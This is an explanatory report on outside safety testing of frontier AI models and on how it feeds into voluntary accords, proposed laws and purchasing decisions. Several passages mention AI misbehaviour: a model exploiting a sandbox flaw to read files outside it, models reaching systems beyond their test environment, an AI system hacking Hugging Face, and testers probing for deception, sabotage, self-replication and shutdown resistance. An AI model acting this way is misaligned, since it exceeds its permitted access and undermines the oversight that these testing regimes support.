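# Third-party safety testing of frontier AI models and its influence on regulation and enterprise adoption

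## What third-party safety testing is and who does it

Third-party safety testing is the examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by an outside organisation. Most of it covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Testers look mainly for severe dangers. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether the developer's safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

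Third-party safety testing is new. The US government's testing unit announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, and lawmakers, purchasing officers and executives are still deciding how much weight to give the results. Some people think voluntary testing is trustworthy enough, some want the law to require testing, and others doubt that the tests are good enough to rely on, whoever orders them.

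"Frontier" has no single definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Some laws instead define it by the computing power used in training.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model questions, tasks or staged situations and analyses the responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, contains a typical case. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ran the model on a cyber range, a mock computer network for it to attack. The developer usually makes the separate judgement of whether the score is too high for a public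 release.

In an audit, the auditor examines a company's activities, records and claims to establish whether its statements about itself are accurate, or whether it meets an outside standard. The closest thing to an example is a review by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, its own assessment of the danger that the model might covertly work against the people relying on it. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised text it received on 3 March, and published an account of its review process and of the differences between its two reviews.

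METR called this an external review. Brundage and colleagues think a full audit should involve more. They want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, and to assess the company as a whole. They sort audits into four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet achievable.

A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Accredited firms certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI work, but the certificate covers management processes, not particular models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the field lacked technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which made results hard to compare. Testing is easily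 mistaken for certification. The headline of Key4biz's *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni*, an Italian article on Claude Opus 5.5, refers to the first model "approved" by outsiders, but the article explains that the tests were neither a certification nor an independent permission to release.

### The testers

Developers bring in outside testers to confirm existing results, to check whether a different method gives the same answer, or to provide knowledge the developers lack. The Frontier Model Forum expects this outside knowledge to matter most in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may have neither the data nor the experts.

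Governments also test frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the outside testing of leading models in 2025 and listed both CAISI and UK AISI among the testers of GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. Both examined the model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and tested its safeguards. UK AISI also studies misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its makers and users did not intend. It looked for this in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and again in Claude Opus 5.

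Nonprofits and research groups cover fewer areas, often in more depth. METR focuses on what models can do without help on long tasks, particularly in AI research. With GPT-5, it also examined strategic sabotage and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behaviour. SecureBio tests models for knowledge and skills that could aid a biological attack. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, focuses less on individual models than on how audits should work and who should be allowed to perform them.

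Commercial firms make up the rest. Irregular, known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability, and OpenAI lists Irregular's work on GPT-5.5 next to that of CAISI and UK AISI. Gray Swan runs a platform on which people try to trick models into misbehaving. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described this as the first arrangement of its kind and noted that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, one of several conflicts of interest in the field.

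Third-party testing is uneven across developers. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, told the institute that it had worked with an academy under China's industry ministry. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outside testers without naming them.

### A pre-release test from start to finish

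Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside organisations that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR has described its part in some detail.

METR (2026) assessed, without pay, only how far Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and development. It wanted to judge whether the model would now dramatically accelerate that work at Anthropic, and whether AI had already been doing so while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic was keeping to the thresholds in its own policies, and it took no position on whether the model was aligned.

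For capability testing, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR used five tasks. One was a cut-down version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments to test reasoning other than coding.

According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, a Spanish-language news report, METR saw moderate improvements over Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, but no sudden jump. On long tasks, it noticed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid, and it thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research and development completely. Anthropic's own threshold was a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Its *System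 Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures showed no such doubling and that external testing was consistent with this. That seems fair, though METR was answering its own two questions and had not checked Anthropic's threshold.

In principle, developers then fix the problems that testers find. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which pre-release tests by CAISI and UK AISI uncovered safety problems that the developers dealt with before launch.

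The recorded measures for Opus 5.5 are safeguards that Anthropic chose. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones, so it gave the model the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. It also temporarily set its filters against hacking more cautiously than usual. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), an older model, Opus 4.8, now handles most cybersecurity requests. METR's work concerned AI research, so it is very unlikely to have prompted any of these measures. Frontier Design's contribution is unclear.

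The release decision was Anthropic's. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had written that input from external evaluators contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions. It gives these evaluators versions of a model with and without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations in that card itself.

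METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in the system card and on METR's website on the day of release. Unfavorable findings are sometimes published this way. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it "for transparency".

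Testing terms vary by developer. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. In return, METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering, and could use a second version labelled "railfree", presumably one without the usual guardrails.

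The time outside evaluators get with a model before release has not grown much, if at all. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 was more than two weeks and no more than three. METR had Opus 5.5 for ten business days, or two calendar weeks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure is the longest of several and another evaluator may have had Opus 5.5 for longer than METR did. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five for Grok 4, but the figures came without testers' names, so it is hard to know what anyone did with the time.

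Some testers get far less time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four of those days. NPR reported that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

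### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI works under standing agreements that cover a developer's models over time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The earlier ones, dating from August 2024, were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. CAISI has renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

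These agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure the underlying model, not just what its filters let through. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists convened by CAISI, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which no nonprofit could offer on its own.

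By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not name the models or separate pre-release tests from post-release ones. The count is good evidence that the arrangement is in regular use, but it does not show what the tests found or how often developers changed something as a result.

These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that declines to sign breaks no law. Nothing in NIST's announcement gives CAISI the power to delay or forbid a release. NIST says the agreements are meant to support "voluntary product improvements," among other goals.

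### Four routes from a result to a consequence

Because the testers cannot stop a release themselves, a result matters only if it changes somebody else's decision.

Legislators could make third-party testing matter by requiring it. In autumn 2026, NPR found no law requiring developers to undergo third-party evaluation, though the European Union's AI Act recommended it for large developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the developer cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

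Governments also buy AI systems, and can refuse those that have not been independently examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments include auditing requirements in their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for health and defence systems.

A private company choosing a model could apply the same condition. The argument is partly about cost, since few firms have the staff to examine a frontier model and a shared audit would save each of them from trying. A firm could also show the audit to a court if a deployment caused harm and someone alleged negligence. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to widen the use of AI. Their forecast is untested because audits of the depth they have in mind do not yet exist.

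Finally, the developer can act on a test result by holding a model back or by releasing only part of what it has built. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. It lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5 and let only a small number of trusted partners use it, while the general public got Fable 5, which blocks high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic split Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 the same way in September 2026.

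## The case for voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing expect it to spread without a law, because developers and their customers both have reasons to want it. A developer knows its own models better than any official, and it controls the training runs, the logs and the staff who can fix a fault. Its customers know far less and want someone to vouch for what they are buying. A developer that lets outsiders check its work can offer that assurance, and should win business from one that refuses. Rivals would then have to follow, and companies that were holding back would begin to use AI.

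The Trump administration and several of the largest developers have backed some version of voluntary testing, though they disagree about how long it should stay voluntary. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, summarized the commercial half of the argument as "Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Huang was at the White House on 29 September 2026 for the signing of the main official document supporting this position.

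### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) with the leaders of six companies: Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their missing signatures leave a large gap in an argument about business customers, many of whom get their AI through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

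The accord is about a page long. Every company, it states, is responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
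2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The wording about hacking stemmed from recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment.

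The third layer is closer to an audit than to the model testing that METR or UK AISI does, because the outsider assesses the company's controls. A developer could probably satisfy this layer without any outsider measuring how much its model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

The accord contains no penalties. It carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Trump expected the companies to comply out of self-interest. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that the companies would be policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Two weeks earlier, Musk had proposed a similar arrangement in which leading American and Chinese developers would test one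 another's models before release. The accord states that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ...", but the signatories commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them.

Zuckerberg made the claim about trust most directly. In a post that The Western Journal reproduced, he wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that each lab's models will behave as their makers intend. Earlier, at the White House, he had said this confidence was for "our customers" as well as the American people, and called the accord a start.

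CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 December that the companies that signed the AI accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance. Some signatories already used outside testers, but the audits under the accord have not begun.

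Not everyone who signed or praised the accord wanted the same thing from it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's lead adviser on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" but had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". He seems to like the accord mainly because it keeps the government out, with the testing as an extra. Amodei also called the accord "a start" but wants much more to follow, including a federal agency with the power to block a model's release.

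### An industry body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and is now its chair, had proposed a more organised form of voluntary testing in July 2026. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that the United States set up a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

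The AI body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above its thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields, and could look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. The body would at first design these tests with developers, then later write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune models to pass. Industry would supply most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent specialists and representatives of open-source developers.

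Hassabis expected the frontier label to carry "significant prestige", which would give developers a reason to want it. But as he describes it, a model earns the label by being powerful, not by passing the safety review, and a buyer could easily confuse the two.

Hassabis defends voluntary testing as the first step towards a mandate because he thinks a test should be shown to work before the law depends on it. Once the review had proved effective, developers could deploy only frontier models that passed it in the American market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's proposal for a regulator that is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration and has blocking powers from the first day.

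The idea won support quickly. Nadella endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads a safety research nonprofit, understood the pragmatic case but wanted a clear and precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. Other critics pointed to FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

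By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The planned body would resemble FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but without a government agency like the SEC overseeing it.

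### How a seal could pay for itself

The economic case for certification starts from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose a careful developer spends 80 to supply a model that is worth 100 to a buyer, and a careless developer spends 20 on a model worth 40. Both make the same claims in their advertising. If half the models on offer come from careful developers, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. The careful developer loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers realize that only careless developers remain, and the price falls to 40.

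If a test costs 10 and only the careful model can pass it, a seal showing that it passed lets that model sell for 100. That covers the test and the developer's other costs of 80, leaving a profit of 10. The careless model still sells for 40. The careful developer pays for the test without any law requiring it, because it could not stay in business otherwise.

Economists also explain how such proof spreads, through a process they call unraveling. When the best seller proves its quality, buyers infer that the silent sellers are worse on average and offer them less. The best of the silent sellers then benefits from proving its quality too, and the process repeats until only the worst sellers have not proved theirs. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews this literature and reports that buyers in certification experiments paid sizable premiums for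 quality that a credible third party had verified. It also gives a reason to doubt that unraveling will happen in AI. Developers can choose which benchmark results to publish, and staying silent can be profitable when no enforceable rule forbids it.

Candour also carries risks. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company which documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a company that writes little avoids this. The first step of the unraveling may therefore not happen by itself.

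Papakonstantinou and colleagues nevertheless make the fullest argument for certification as a signal to buyers. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and made up of investors, but they closely resemble Akerlof's buyers, who care about quality but cannot see it.

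Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the precedent of SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how securely a company handles its customers' data. Large companies began to ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report before buying, and the suppliers asked the same of their own suppliers, until the standard became close to compulsory for anyone selling to big firms. AI certification could spread in the same way while the law catches up. They accept that law has more force and democratic authority, but they think it moves too slowly to shape incentives in a fast market, since developers may have moved on to the next generation of systems by the time a statute takes effect.

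Brundage and colleagues similarly expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain a competitive advantage. They warn that without audits, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less.

All of this depends on two conditions. The first is that the seal tracks quality. If the careless developer in the example could also buy the seal for 10, buyers would learn nothing from it and go back to offering 70, and the careful developer would have wasted the cost of the test. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the companies they certify, and cites TrustArc (formerly TRUSTe), which certified websites' privacy practices, as a notable case of certification gone wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the certifying institution to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, a requirement that a body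 founded and funded by developers would struggle to meet.

The second condition is that buyers act on the seal. If they choose on price or capability, the careful developer pays 10 and gets nothing back. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave consumers a recognised mark with documented value in purchasing.

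Buyers also care little about some aspects of a model's quality. A bank that licenses a chatbot will care whether it leaks customer records, but it bears almost none of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that resists such use. Insurance could partly solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the standardised risk data that insurers need before they will cover developers, and an insurer that might have to pay for a catastrophe would care whether the model resists such use. This works only to the extent that the law makes developers liable for the harm.

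### The objection to mandates, and a reply

Supporters of voluntary testing worry that required testing would delay releases and burden small companies most. They also object to the power it would give officials. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has accused the administration of creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

That remark was about a voluntary scheme. In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a framework under which a developer may submit certain closed models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The administration declined to publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some people in the industry feared customers would move towards "government-approved" models and away from open-source ones, which the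 framework appears to leave out. If buyers favour approved models, sellers who cannot get approval will be hurt, and if the government controls approval, the scheme may be hard to distinguish from licensing.

The accord avoids that problem by leaving the checking to private auditors, and critics have focused on this arrangement. The accord does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. Even so, *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) correctly points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it misses the major risks. A careless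 developer could therefore buy a favourable report that customers might still take as an endorsement of the whole system.

Supporters can answer that the signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and that the planned Standards Authority would certify auditors. But the companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and the authority may not open until 2027, so the first auditors could start work before anyone has decided what qualifications they need.

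## The case for testing required by law

Supporters of a legal mandate want Congress to settle what the accord leaves to its signatories, such as who may audit a developer and what happens to one that stops cooperating. At present, a developer that stops cooperating faces no consequences. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to this on 2 June 2026, when President Trump issued the executive order behind the voluntary 30-day review. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), published by his office that day, he said the order "lacks real teeth". He credited "good actors" with helping the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he did not trust that to remain the norm.

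A developer need not refuse outright. OpenAI broke no law when it gave SecureBio less time with Astra than the two had agreed.

Competition gives even a well-meaning developer a reason to cut tests short. Suppose two developers have rival models nearly ready and will earn 100 between them. If both test thoroughly, they launch together and earn 50 each. If only one skips testing, it launches first and earns 70, and the other earns 30. Skipping also leads to accidents that cost the developer 10 on average. If its rival tests, a developer ends up with 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. If its rival skips, it ends up with 40 by skipping and 30 by testing. Each does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with 40 instead of the 50 they would have had if both had tested. If the law fined developers more than 10 for skipping, each would do better by testing.

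Dario Amodei makes a similar case for regulation. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, interprets him as limiting intervention to market failures, including cases where developers face a collective action problem, and quotes his call for government actions "that bind everyone". In September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down, but said the only part of his plan Anthropic could carry out alone was giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The earlier example leaves out customers. If they paid enough extra for tested models, developers would choose testing even without a fine, and supporters of the accord expect this to happen.

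Frontier models also put people other than the developer's customers at risk. In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. No purchasing decision by OpenAI's customers would have protected Hugging Face. An article republished by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reports that the hack spurred lawmakers to push for compulsory testing before deployment.

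The hack seems to have happened while OpenAI was still testing the models, so a required review just before public release would probably have come too late. The hack is a better argument for rules covering what a developer does internally. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July, has such rules. The L.A. Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called the act the strongest federal proposal up to that point.

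After Jensen Huang, one of the accord's signatories, testified to the Senate on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued more broadly against self-policing, saying Huang's actions showed why Congress had to legislate. But the hearing was about Nvidia and the security of its chips, so it's weak evidence about how developers treat outside testers.

A mandate could also restrain officials. According to the article from Lieu's office, the White House had recently clamped down on models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks. If the government is going to restrict models anyway, a statute can at least require it to give reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to state the factual basis for a final emergency order in writing.

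### One rule for every vendor

OpenAI makes the commercial argument for a mandate. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption", because people and institutions will not adopt technology they don't trust.

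Testing required by law would help buyers by making assessments comparable. While developers choose their own auditors and agree the scope with them, a purchasing officer has to judge the auditor as well as the model. If the law specifies who may assess a developer and against what standard, the officer only has to judge the model, and a vendor gains less by finding a lenient auditor. Vendors would benefit too. Obernolte said his bill would give them "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and the bill's uniform standards are meant to prevent a patchwork of state ones.

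The bill as written would give buyers limited help in comparing vendors. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier, so a buyer comparing OpenAI with a small vendor would still be comparing a verified company with an unverified one. The verifier would also look only at catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That would be of little help to a bank worried about leaked customer records. A mandate might help buyers more by reducing the chance that an accident or a sudden government order takes away a model their business depends on.

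### Private verifiers or government reviewers

Obernolte and Trahan would leave the assessment to private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed this approach and promotes it to legislators, supports their proposal. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement (Fathom, 2026) that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". A test written into a statute stays there until Congress amends it. By then every new model might pass it easily, or developers might have learned to train models for it.

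The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the standard but leaves the method open. An organisation applying for a verifier's licence would submit its benchmarks and methods, along with a plan for keeping them up to date. Several verifiers could then compete with different approaches. The department would have to revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete or if models it had verified did not meet the standard. In the latter case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception is sensible because it rewards verifiers for documenting problems.

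The threat of losing a licence deters bad work only if someone notices it, and catastrophes are too rare to expose much of it. Suppose the companies that a careless verifier approves have a combined 5% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still about 60%, and in that case the verifier's record will look as good as a careful one's. The bill partly addresses this by letting the department order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. But the department then needs people who can recognise a poor assessment, which is much of the expertise the bill relies on the private market to supply.

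The verifiers would be accountable mostly to the department, although Fathom describes them as "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, because one court judgment could bankrupt them. But under this bill, a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

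Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviewing. In Washington on 17 November, he said outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Testers would need clearances because some of the relevant information about weapons is secret. The American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could aid serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

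The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests in its commentary on OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. The government would have only about five frontier developers to cover. The institute also notes that although the blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness, because it would also allow release if the government ran out of time.

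Capacity is a problem for private verifiers too. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. It also warns that developers might shop for an agreeable verifier, a risk that government review largely avoids.

Congress could pass both bills. Under one, the NSA would examine a model's abilities in a few dangerous fields shortly before release. Under the other, a licensed verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally and for the risk of losing control of one. Gottheimer's complaint that private assessments are not enough is persuasive on weapons, where secrecy matters most, but weaker on a developer's everyday controls, which the NSA would have little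 chance to observe in 30 days.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment, the first time the company had supported such a federal mandate, although it did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI wants outside assessment to be part of a wider set of rules that also covers cybersecurity and incident reporting. It would apply the frontier rules only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. AVERI goes further and supports required audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

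A company that asks to be regulated invites suspicion, because a large developer can absorb costs that might put a rival out of business. Amodei faced this charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he answered that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. OpenAI should also be judged by the content of the regulation it supports. On private verification, its preferred limit is fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which would spare small firms.

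### The power to stop a release

A law can require testing and still leave the release decision to the developer. Amodei objected to that in an essay published on 10 June 2026. He called for compulsory third-party testing and wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks, as quoted by the Miami Herald. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time. Amodei's plan combines outside testers with a government veto, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint had a government tester with no veto.

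Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. Fathom considers this too late to intervene and wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

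Other proposals rely less on test results. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. Even this ban would require testing models for certain abilities, because the bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down.

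### Boilers, aircraft and medicines

David Sacks has mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Supporters of mandatory testing can point to industries that have done well under safety inspection, and steam power is a popular example.

In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount how more than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, the origin of the TÜV inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. The case resembles AI in that owners could not easily judge the danger alone and bystanders could die. But the owners founded the association themselves, so its origins support voluntary testing at least as well as testing required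 by law. Koivula and Tlaie conclude instead that trusted inspectors should be in place before the first disaster.

The technical comparison between boilers and AI models is weaker. A qualified technician could have spotted the brewery's fault, and boilers failed often enough for inspectors to learn which faults mattered. AI testers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from, and a model can become more dangerous when a user gives it better tools.

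Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. A regulator certifies an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it, and can ground the fleet if a fault appears later. The government could do much the same with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it could not withdraw one whose weights (the numbers that make the model work) people had already downloaded. Aviation regulators also check designs against detailed engineering standards that took decades to develop.

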